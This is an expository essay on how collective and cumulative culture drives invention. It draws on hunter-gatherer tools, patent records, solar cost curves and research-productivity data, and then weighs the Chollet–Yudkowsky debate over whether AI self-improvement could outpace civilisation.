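Hunter-gatherers usually live in small bands, but most members of a band are not close relatives, and skills travel between bands. The Penan of Borneo lure pigs and deer by imitating macaque calls. The most skilled users of this technique learned it from neighbouring farmers, who said they had learned it from another group of hunters. In Siberia, snowmobiles put too much strain on the Khanty's traditional sledges. One man built a stronger sledge with features borrowed from Russian horse-drawn ones, and relatives passed the design from community to community.

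*Greater than the sum of its parts?* presents a simple model of how much such links could matter. In the model, twice as many people invent twice as many tools, and each tool is half as likely to disappear because more people know how to make it. Doubling the population therefore gives it four times as many tools. If people also invent tools by combining existing ones, the number of combinations grows with the fourth power of population, so doubling the population gives 16 times as many. Two equal, isolated groups have at most twice as many tools between them as one. Joining them would produce at least twice as many ordinary tools as they had apart, and at least eight times as many combinations. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, especially that the risk of losing a tool falls in exact proportion to the number of people.

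In *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, Migliano and colleagues (2020) gave wireless sensors to Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines to record who spent time near whom. The Agta live in families within camps, and people often move between camps. The researchers then simulated the discovery of plant medicines on the recorded networks, using a task modelled on Derex and Boyd's remedy game. The simulated Agta discovered combined remedies sooner than a population in which everyone was connected to everyone else, because separate clusters developed different remedies and visitors brought them together.

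The study uses a real network but simulates the inventions, and separation helps in its task for the same reason it did in the original game. The results show that the way the Agta live would suit this kind of recombination, but not that they invented more because of it.

### Numbers, connection and risk

The evidence that contact between groups matters is somewhat better than the evidence for population size alone, although it comes from fewer cases. About 5,500 Tiwi lived on two islands 50 kilometres off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Henrich cites a comparison of 23 foraging societies in which the Tiwi tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools. Many much smaller groups had more complex tools. But the Tiwi also lived in the tropics, where the risk of hunger may have been lower, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of contact.

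The findings about risk count against the claim about population size, but not in the same way against the social claim. A dangerous environment can explain why an Inuit hunter wanted a harpoon, but not how he knew how to make one. He learned that from other people, and a lone hunter with the same need would have been very unlikely to work out the whole design.

Specialisation complicates the result for farmers in a similar way. Vaesen and colleagues note that larger societies usually have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters. Neither the Pacific study nor the study of farmers and herders allowed for this. If specialists explain the results, Henrich's account of copying loses support, but the social claim does not, because a blacksmith can specialise only if other people grow the food.

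The record therefore supports the social claim mainly in its weaker form, that people depend on skills they learn from others and can lose useful ones when they are cut off. It doesn't establish how many people a group needs to invent or maintain complex tools. The Inuit cases show that a few hundred people can maintain such tools, at least for a time, but inventing them may have taken more people, and archaeologists rarely know how many contributed to a design before anyone recorded it.

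## What patents, prices and research budgets show

Archaeologists rarely know how many people contributed to a tool, but modern technologies are much better documented. The US Patent Office has files going back to 1790, manufacturers know what their products used to cost, and companies report what they spend on research. Some figures based on these records describe the technologies themselves, while others mostly reflect how officials and authors handle paperwork.

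### New combinations in US patents

Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how often inventors combine existing technologies. They relied on the roughly 161,000 codes that patent examiners assign. Each code stands for a fairly specific capability, such as using superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. Examiners assign codes only for what makes an invention new, not for the other technologies it uses.

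About 60 percent of patents added a new combination of codes and 40 percent reused an old one, a split that hardly changed in two centuries. For example, if an earlier patent has codes A and B, a later patent with the same two codes reuses that combination, while the first patent with C, D and E adds a new one. A single code counts as a new combination the first time it appears alone. Overall, 77 percent of patents had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 percent at the end of the period.

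New patent technology codes became much rarer after about 1870, while patents and combinations of codes kept growing. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion possible pairs, so inventors are in no danger of running out of combinations.

The slowdown in new codes is poor evidence that people have stopped putting new phenomena to use. By this count, inventors had used about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century and added only about 11,000 over the next century, which produced the transistor and the nuclear reactor. One likely reason for the small later count is that when examiners create a code, they also attach it to every earlier patent that fits, which makes the capability look older. In the early decades, inventors were also rushing to patent technologies that people already used.

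The 60 percent figure is more useful, but it also depends on the examiners. If they assign more codes to each patent, an exact match with an earlier patent becomes less likely, even if inventors work as before. A new combination can also be modest. An earlier version of the paper, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, measured how often all the codes on a patent with several codes came from the same broad class of technology. The share was about half before 1930 and about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War, and it had returned to about half by the end of the period. Yet combining closely related technologies can matter a great deal. The patent for recombinant DNA, a major breakthrough, had 24 codes, and 20 of them came from one class.

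Even so, the patent figures are more informative than lists of famous examples, because they could have come out differently. *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of 100 discoveries and 100 inventions in which all were combinations, which suggests that nothing could have failed the test. The patent figures also bear on the equation in which a fixed share of all possible combinations succeeds. That equation implies growth much faster than exponential, but the number of patents has grown only roughly exponentially, as one would expect if the number of people trying combinations determines the pace of invention.

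### Simultaneous invention

If inventors combine what is available, people with access to the same parts should often arrive at the same invention. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly (2010). Five men had claims to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

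Existing parts may not be enough. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* adds that a good number of investigators must also be working on the problem.

Critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same invention, according to INSEAD Knowledge. This vagueness matters in cases like the integrated circuit, which the writer Brian Potter, quoted by (Roughly) Daily, gives as an example of multiple invention, by Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce. Kilby's wired version could not have scaled up, so his patent alone would not have led to the modern chip.

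Ogburn and Thomas counted only inventions that several people made independently, so their list also can't show what share of all inventions had several inventors. That share could indicate how replaceable inventors are. Suppose that, on average, one person would independently reach a given invention within some period, and that the actual number varies by chance (following a Poisson distribution). Nobody would make the invention in 37 percent of cases, exactly one person would in another 37 percent, and two or more would in 26 percent. Among inventions that somebody made, about 42 percent would have several inventors. If the average were only 0.1, about 5 percent would.

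In this example, several people often make the same invention, yet more than a third of possible inventions are not made until a later period. Individuals can therefore affect when an invention arrives, even if somebody would have made it eventually. *Progression of the Inevitable* reports that 23 people invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, but it also says that proving inevitability convincingly would require running history again.

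The list, like the second transistor built in Paris, suggests that particular inventors were replaceable, but not that the earlier work was, since everyone who claimed to have invented the steamboat relied on the existing steam engine. It also shows that a society with many inventors duplicates some of their work.

### How solar panels became cheap

Patents show little about how much each improvement was worth. Costs are a better guide, because a manufacturer can measure the cost of producing a watt of solar power without relying on a patent examiner's judgment of what is new about the panel.

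For many technologies, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This relationship is the experience curve:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*Q* / *Q*₀)^−*b*

Here *Q* is everything produced so far, *C* is the current unit cost, and *C*₀ and *Q*₀ are the starting values. Each doubling of *Q* reduces the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^−*b*. For solar panels this fraction has been about 20 percent since the 1970s, so *b* is about 0.32. Ten doublings, which multiply *Q* by about 1,000, would reduce the cost to 11 percent of its original level. Each doubling requires twice as many new panels as the one before.

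The curve does not explain why costs fall. Producing more panels may teach manufacturers to make them more cheaply, but cheaper panels also sell better, which raises production. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) therefore starts from an engineering formula for the cost of a silicon panel, which fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt between 1980 and 2012, in 2015 dollars.

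The fall in cost is hard to divide among its causes because their effects multiply. An improvement that halves all costs saves about $14.50 when a watt costs $29, but only about 50 cents when it costs $1. Kavlak and her co-authors treated the changes as many small steps happening together, which gives each cause a share in proportion to the logarithm of its effect on each part of the cost.

| Change between 1980 and 2012 | Share of the fall in cost |
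|---|---|
| Panels converted 15.2% of sunlight instead of 8% | 23% |
| Glass, metal pastes and other non-silicon materials cost less per unit of area | 21% |
| Silicon fell from $126 to $26 per kilogram | 16% |
| Thinner wafers and less waste reduced the silicon needed | 14% |
| Wafers grew from 90 to 243 square centimetres | 11% |
| Typical factories grew from 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 11% |
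| Usable output rose from 75% to 95% | 7% |
| Other factory costs rose | −4% |

No single change accounts for even a quarter of the fall, much as with the Cornish engines. Kavlak and her co-authors attributed 59 percent of the fall to research and development, 22 percent to economies of scale and only 7 percent to learning by doing, meaning small improvements from routine production. These shares depend on judgements about which activity led to each change. Factory experience may also have helped manufacturers make larger wafers and waste less silicon, in which case the share for learning by doing should be higher.

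Institutions also contributed to the fall in solar costs. If private companies produced half of the benefit from research, policies that created a market for solar power account for about 60 percent of the fall. This estimate probably overstates the policies' effect, because it treats all private research as a response to them.

The 2018 paper put the contribution of other industries at no more than about 23 percent. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, instead identified 81 specific innovations, including the crystal-growing method that Gordon Teal had used for transistors. pv magazine reports that most of them came from outside the solar industry. The two results are compatible because a count of innovations does not measure how much each one saved, and because the 2025 paper covers inverters and installation as well as panels.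 Both show that solar manufacturers benefited from knowledge developed for other purposes.

### The price of AI performance

Roodman and Bye (2026) applied a similar idea to AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

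If the price of AI performance fell by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, as it does for solar panels, a 13-fold fall would require cumulative output to grow nearly 3,000-fold. So either the price of AI performance falls much faster with experience than the price of solar panels does, or it falls mainly for other reasons. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The cost of a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, and by 32 percent a quarter after two years.

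Other estimates of the fall in price are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Companies may also tune their models to well-known tests, and investors may be subsidising prices. Kavlak and her co-authors avoided a similar problem by using manufacturers' costs instead of market prices.

Roodman and Bye also find that AI prices have fallen four times faster than those of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than those of lithium batteries. But such comparisons depend on which years they cover. As Tom's Hardware points out, the figures for computing end in 2001, and detailed tracking of AI prices begins only in 2023.

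The 13-fold figure measures how quickly the price of an existing ability falls, not the cost of creating a new one. The cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably pays for serving customers, so it doesn't measure research effort. Still, prices for users can fall sharply while developers pay increasing amounts for each advance.

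### More researchers for the same growth

The same thing happened with computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as

growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This estimate includes spending on equipment as well as staff, and gives less weight to researchers who earn less.

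*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, compares growth in chip density with the research effort behind it. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about every two years, a growth rate of about 35 percent a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. The size of the fall depends on whose spending is included. The most conservative measure gives a factor of 8. Counting only Intel and AMD gives 352, but Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of a small company.

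Research productivity also fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the companies in the sample. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed by a factor of nearly two, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Nintil, a blog that examines the paper critically, mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that extended the result beyond the United States.

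These figures depend heavily on counting ideas as percentage improvements. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts as the same output as going from a billion to two billion. A chip had about three million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, so each unit of research effort was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors a year as it had in 1971. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge this, and suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages suit the study of economic growth, which economists also measure in percentages, but the result does not mean researchers have become worse at inventing things.

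Duplication could explain part of the decline. If two laboratories solve the same problem, spending doubles but yields no extra ideas. Bloom and his co-authors allow for this by assuming that the output of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 0.75. The 18-fold increase in chip research then counts as about a 9-fold increase, so productivity falls by a factor of about 9 instead of 18. Nobody knows the right exponent, but duplication would have to be extreme to explain the whole decline.

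### Longer training and larger teams

Another possible cause is that each generation has more to learn. Benjamin Jones (not Bloom's co-author Charles Jones) made this argument, known as the burden of knowledge, in 2009. As Bloom and his co-authors summarise it, inventors are older when they first patent something and research teams have grown, because people need more training before they can add anything new. The growth in team size matches Derex's expectation that populations cope with accumulated knowledge by dividing it among more people, as Hollywood film crews did.

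Longer training alone would have little effect on the figures for research productivity, because companies' research budgets mostly don't include the years that future employees spend at university. The burden of knowledge would have to reduce measured productivity in other ways, for instance if narrower specialists need more colleagues to finish a project and spend more time explaining things to each other. It could also take up some of people's most inventive years.

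Neither trend proves that the burden is the cause. Teams may have grown because equipment became more expensive, or because laboratories now credit people they used to leave out. A patent lists the people who received credit, who may not be exactly the people the work required.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Park and co-authors (2023) used citations to argue that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive, meaning less likely to replace the work they build on. Their measure looks at later papers that cite a given paper, its references, or both:

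*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, *b* the number that cite both the paper and its references, and *c* the number that cite only the references. If later authors stop citing the older work, *D* approaches 1. If they always cite it alongside the paper, *D* approaches −1.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that faulty data produced the decline. If a database lacks a paper's reference list, no later paper can appear to cite those references, so *b* and *c* in the formula are both zero. Such a paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has been cited at least once. If these gaps are more common in older records, science will seem to have become less disruptive even if it hasn't.

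This is a serious objection, and correcting the data would not remove every problem. When authors list more references, later papers have more chances to share one of them, which lowers the score. The score can therefore fall even if the way people make discoveries has not changed. Citation scores are the least direct evidence of a slowdown in technology. The figures for chips and crops do not depend on citations.

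### Nature, learning and institutions

Research productivity may be falling because further progress is inherently harder, because people take too long to learn what is already known, or because institutions waste researchers' effort. The figures don't separate these causes, but AI would affect each one differently.

Some natural limits are easy to see, such as the 100 percent ceiling on solar manufacturers' usable output. Manufacturers have raised that output from 75 to 95 percent, so the last five points could reduce costs by only about 5 percent. AI systems could reach such a limit sooner but couldn't raise it. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that chip research became less productive so quickly because research effort grew so quickly and used up the easier ideas. Adding AI researchers would then have the same effect as adding human ones, unless the AI researchers found a new phenomenon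 to exploit.

AI could help much more if the main problem is human learning. Developers can copy a trained system, whereas every new engineer has to learn from the beginning. A system that knew several fields well could also do some of the work that now requires a team of specialists. AI's advantage would be smaller in fields that depend on tacit knowledge, as early laser building did.

Institutional problems would be harder to solve by adding intelligence. Rival laboratories that keep secrets will duplicate each other's work whether they employ people or machines, and similar machines may duplicate even more. In solar power, permits, installation and other "soft" costs have fallen more slowly than equipment costs, and Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues include faster permitting among the innovations that helped. An AI system could fill in a permit application, but a local authority would still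 have to approve it.

Seed companies, hospitals and chipmakers work under very different rules, yet research productivity has fallen in all three areas, often at similar rates. This counts somewhat against a purely institutional explanation. It is harder to tell whether productivity falls because the easier ideas run out or because researchers have more to learn, since both happen together. Yin and Wang's finding that records become rarer as attempts accumulate fits a natural limit, but the later attempts may also have required more training. A better test would compare fields in which the remaining problems are about equally hard but newcomers need very different amounts of training. If learning is the main obstacle, AI should raise productivity most where training takes longest.

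## The argument that intelligence lies in civilisation, and the replies

In 2010 the software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam argued against an abrupt intelligence explosion by pointing to chipmakers, which design each new processor on computers that contain earlier ones. Faster chips let Intel's engineers run more detailed simulations and leave more of the design work to software, so each product made the company better at designing the next. Naam concluded that Intel's people and computers together were already a superhuman intelligence that improved itself. Yet the company's percentage growth had slowed as it got larger, and so had Google's.

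Several later writers have developed this into a general argument that the intelligence behind technology belongs to civilisation as a whole. On this view, a very capable machine would be one more contributor and could not get far ahead by trying to improve itself, but critics dispute almost every step of the argument.

### Ability as a stock of tools

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* extends Naam's example to the whole economy. It treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and argues that this ability consists of having tools in a broad sense. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* sorts these tools into five kinds: specialised brain processes, such as the one for recognising faces; useful body parts, such as vocal cords; physical devices; language and ideas learned from others; and an economy that supplies people with laptops none of them could build alone. A machine that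 matched a human brain would have the first kind but still need most of the rest.

People have always used their newest tools to build newer ones, so in Vinding's view machines that design machines would continue a familiar process. Vinding also doubts that human programmers are the main obstacle to better AI. If a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, they would soon run short of chips and energy, and to go faster they would have to improve the whole economy.

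The AI researcher François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky (2017), in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, quotes most of its main passages and answers them one at a time. Chollet held that people's environment, not their brains, now limits what they can do. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing. He argued that no individual today can build a machine more intelligent than a person, though billions of people who build on each other's work may eventually manage it. He expected that such a machine would be no more able than any of us to design its own successor alone.

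The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in the New Yorker in 2021. In a passage that Choe Lab's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?* (2021) quotes, he describes double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates as cognitive tools. He argues that people are no more intelligent than they used to be, but they have more of these tools and can use them to invent better ones, so self-improvement happens to civilisations and not to individuals.

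Chiang also imagines a program as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year. He compares this to locking a person in a room for a century with a single assignment. The blogger cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objects that nobody can attach a second brain to a person, whereas developers can give a program more computing power and often get a more capable one. Developers could also run thousands of copies and let them read each other's work. That would answer Chiang's objection about the locked room, but only because the copies would form a small society.

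Yudkowsky points out that a machine that depends on tools need not be slow, because it could have a fast, direct connection to them, while people use their tools through speech, reading and typing. Chollet had noted that the growth of factories, empires and investments also helps them grow further, but does not become explosive. Yudkowsky answers that the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, and a very fast one, so the existence of slow loops does not show that a new one will be slow.

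Intel is a poor precedent for either side. Its sales depend on its customers as well as its engineers, so sales growth is a bad measure of self-improvement. Chip density is a better measure, and it kept doubling about every two years, but only while research effort rose 18-fold. Better computers evidently did not let the industry manage with fewer researchers, which supports Naam. However, Intel could not copy its engineers or make them think faster. A machine that did the engineers' work would remove that limit but leave others, such as the time it takes to build a factory. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how fast such self-improvement could go, and economists have since tried to estimate it.

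The computer scientist Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, accepts Chollet's point that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. But Boaz argues that science has sped up because scientists use its results to do more science, for example when physicists run simulations on computers that quantum physics made possible. Boaz also argues that discoveries would come faster if somebody could simulate a large population of average people at high speed. So one can locate intelligence in civilisation and still expect machines to speed up discovery.

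### What clever people show about clever machines

Chollet supported his argument with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over every possible problem. He took this to mean that intelligence is always specialised, whether for the life of an octopus or the life of a human.

The problems people actually face are not a random sample of all possible problems, however, and Yudkowsky uses coins to explain why this matters. Suppose you have seen a coin land heads *M* times and tails *N* times, and at first you considered every degree of bias equally likely. The probability that you should give to heads on the next toss is

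(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the formula gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. It works for a coin with any fixed bias, while "always say 73 percent" works only for a coin with that bias. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, whereas the formula would stay close to one half. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, none of these methods would beat guessing, but then nobody could learn anything from experience. In a world with regularities, some methods do well on many more problems than others.

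This refutes the argument from the theorem but does not settle how much experience a general method needs before it is useful. Yudkowsky agrees that it always needs some, and objects only to inferring from this that it needs so much that progress must be slow.

Chollet also argued that if individual intelligence were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and they mostly don't. Yudkowsky replied with an argument from genetics. If a new mental ability required ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex machinery in the brain must therefore be nearly universal, and even John von Neumann had just a slightly better version of the standard human brain. A machine could be a hundred times larger or a million times faster than a human brain,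 so the lives of clever people are not much of a guide to what it could do, though they are also no evidence that it could do a great deal.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, questions whether people are really so similar. Some writers picture a scale on which a village idiot scores 90, Einstein 100, and a future AI system many hundreds. Vinding compares this with chess ratings:

| Player | Approximate rating |
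|---|---|
| Beginner | 300 |
| Novice | 800 |
| Expert | 2,000–2,199 |
| Magnus Carlsen, highest human rating | 2,882 |
| Best possible machine (estimate) | 3,600 |

In chess, the gap between a beginner and Magnus Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Computers could beat novices in the 1950s, but they needed over four decades and about a million times more computing power to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

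Vinding admits that chess is only one example. It also favours the argument, because chess players can't improve beyond perfect play, while engineers can usually improve a design further. Even a small gap near the top can be decisive. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1.7 percent of the available game points, mostly from draws.

### Three days of Go

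Human skill at Go seems to fit Chollet's view well, because players learn from stronger players and from a large stock of recorded games. Yudkowsky agrees that no person could reinvent all this alone and then beat professionals. DeepMind's first AlphaGo program also learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

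AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search used both to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search better, which produced better games to learn from. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was stronger than every earlier version.

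AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go by playing against itself, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has learned. Yudkowsky asks why a more general system could not overtake human knowledge of reasoning and science in the same way. Silver and Hassabis (*AlphaGo Zero*, 2017) describe doing without human input as a long-standing ambition, because human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

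Whether the result carries over depends on what made practice so effective. AlphaGo Zero could calculate exactly what each move would do to the board. It learned who had won at the end of every game, with almost no effort, and it always had an opponent of its own strength. It also played millions of games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 270 years to play even one million, so the three days of training reflect the speed of the computers more than the amount of experience.

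Engineers seldom have a perfect simulator, because they don't know all the rules. Shockley's first transistor design, for example, failed because of electrons trapped at the surface, which nobody had yet taken into account. A program that practised in a simulator based on the theory of 1945 would have learned to produce designs that worked in the simulator but failed when built. To find the error, it or its operators would have had to build a device and measure it. A better reasoner might need fewer such experiments, but we can't infer how many fewer from the example of Go.

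Protein folding, the way a chain of amino acids takes its shape, is an intermediate case. Naam used it as an example of a problem where extra computing power helps little. Gwern, a writer on AI, points to AlphaFold 2, a later DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of many proteins very accurately. A problem can be extremely hard in general and still have good shortcuts for the cases that matter. But AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and DeepMind could not have replaced those measurements with self-play. Its success therefore counts against Naam's argument from difficulty, but doesn't support the idea that a machine can do without other people's work.

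Naam's other example has held up better. In his debate with Dvorsky, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, he pointed out that drug development had become exponentially slower while computers became exponentially faster. Part of drug development is giving drugs to patients and waiting, and calculation can't entirely replace that.

Mathematics and software are closer to Go, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. AI research is in between. Researchers can test many ideas automatically, but a full-scale test uses a great deal of hardware and electricity, both of which Vinding expects to run short. The lesson of AlphaGo Zero therefore applies to self-improving AI only to the extent that small experiments predict the results of large ones.

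### One champion against a crowd

Yudkowsky also argues that people combine their abilities badly. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. He won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky concludes that a thousand human brains working in parallel are not a thousand times as powerful as one, probably because speech connects them so slowly.

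The game was closer than this suggests, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two colleagues. On its tenth turn, the crowd chose a move that nobody had played in a recorded game. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the crowd's four official advisers, had found it, and some commentators later thought the crowd's position was at least equal. Krush then kept a running record of every suggestion and refutation from the discussion forum, which saved people from repeating each other's analysis. Much stronger players began to send her their ideas. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

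Later matches had mixed results. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024. In 2025 Carlsen drew with more than 143,000 players, who had five coaches. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35 percent of the players voted on move five for a move that would have lost a piece. That move came within 700 votes of being chosen.

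Voting on a chess move is also an unusual kind of cooperation, because everyone works on the same small decision and most of the effort is redundant. The people who made extreme ultraviolet lithography possible divided the work: some made mirrors and others made lasers. Civilisation gets much of its power from this division of labour and from knowledge inherited from earlier generations, and Kasparov himself had learned a great deal from earlier players. His win is good evidence that adding minds to a single decision helps little, but it doesn't suggest that one mind could replace an industry.

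### Large models as social technologies

Chollet and Chiang wrote before most people had used a chatbot. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to the systems that followed. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what many producers and buyers know, although none of them knows all of it. A language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

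Farrell and colleagues argue that social technologies of this kind are useful only because individual people can observe the world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals. A society that only passed information around would have nothing new to pass on. They accept that a machine could in principle do these things too, but considered all systems that existed at the time very far from doing so.

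That was a judgement about the AI of early 2025, and it no longer fits AI agents that run a test, look at the result and change their approach. The more lasting part of the argument is about where a model's knowledge comes from. But students can go beyond what their textbooks taught them, so the source of someone's knowledge does not limit what they can do with it.

James Evans, who co-wrote that article, has since made a bolder claim with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew with group size. Language then let people accumulate knowledge without each having to reconstruct it, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep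 grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence. They predict that billions of people will work with even more AI agents, some of which will copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. They find something like a debate between different viewpoints even inside single reasoning models. They think the picture of one enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, and they recommend as much work on institutions for agents as on the agents themselves.

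The history is suggestive, but it consists of a handful of cases, and the emergence of humans fits badly because individual brains also grew, to about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. The later leaps were social because people could not enlarge their brains or connect them directly, so they could only organise themselves better. AI developers can both improve individual systems and organise them better, and we cannot tell from the historical record which will bring larger gains.

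The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research gives a more practical reason to keep machines and people together. He argues that AI systems cut off from people lack the feedback that would keep them stable and useful. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* describes a talk in which he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, democracies and corporations. One of his examples was the Japanese system of kaizen, in which factories told workers enough about the wider process for them to improve their own step. Weyl's argument is a reason to expect mixed systems to work better at present, but it would apply less to a machine that could get its feedback from instruments.

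### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Holme objects in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that people in groups also make each other more stupid. In a 2026 reply to Evans and colleagues, he suggested that the two effects may now cancel out. If so, a surplus of collective intelligence brought people to their present knowledge, AI systems absorbed that knowledge, and neither people nor AI can now get much further.

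Holme offers this only as a possibility. His main evidence is that academic research yields less and less for the money, but returns could also be falling because researchers have already found the easier ideas. If the two effects exactly balanced, a society would stop progressing, but chips and solar panels have kept improving.

But the mechanism is real, although nobody has measured its strength. In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, it held back the fully connected groups, whose members all copied the same early success. AI agents that share a design and training data might settle on the same mistake even faster. Holme advises relying less on analogies with human society, including his own, because developers may soon build AI systems that do not resemble people. His caution applies equally to hopes and fears about societies of agents.

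### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky most often replies to Chollet by asking why the same arguments would not prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and communication also gets harder as a brain gets larger, yet only humans have been to the Moon. The reply works against any argument that would rule out all large differences in ability. To show that a better mind would far surpass humans on its own, it also needs the premise that humans owe their success to better individual brains.

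Vinding denies this. A person who has learned nothing from others can no more read or build a computer than a chimpanzee can, and thirty such people would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. Chimpanzees even do better than humans on some tests of working memory. In Vinding's view, humans stand out because they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate well. These abilities let millions of people contribute to a shared stock of knowledge.

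The timing of human progress supports Vinding. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but people have farmed for only about 12,000 years and written for about 5,000. A forum discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, compares chimpanzees with leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't control the forest. Being somewhat more intelligent does not usually give one species power over another, so something else must have happened with humans.

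But culture cannot be the whole explanation, because any educated person can learn some physics and no chimpanzee can, whatever its upbringing. In Dean and colleagues' experiment, chimpanzees gained little from watching a trained companion open the puzzle box. Chollet cited feral children, who grow up without human company and never fully acquire language, as evidence that human intelligence comes from culture. Yudkowsky compares this with sight, since the brain's visual areas don't develop well without anything to see but still owe much of their design to genes. Human children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop normally without them.

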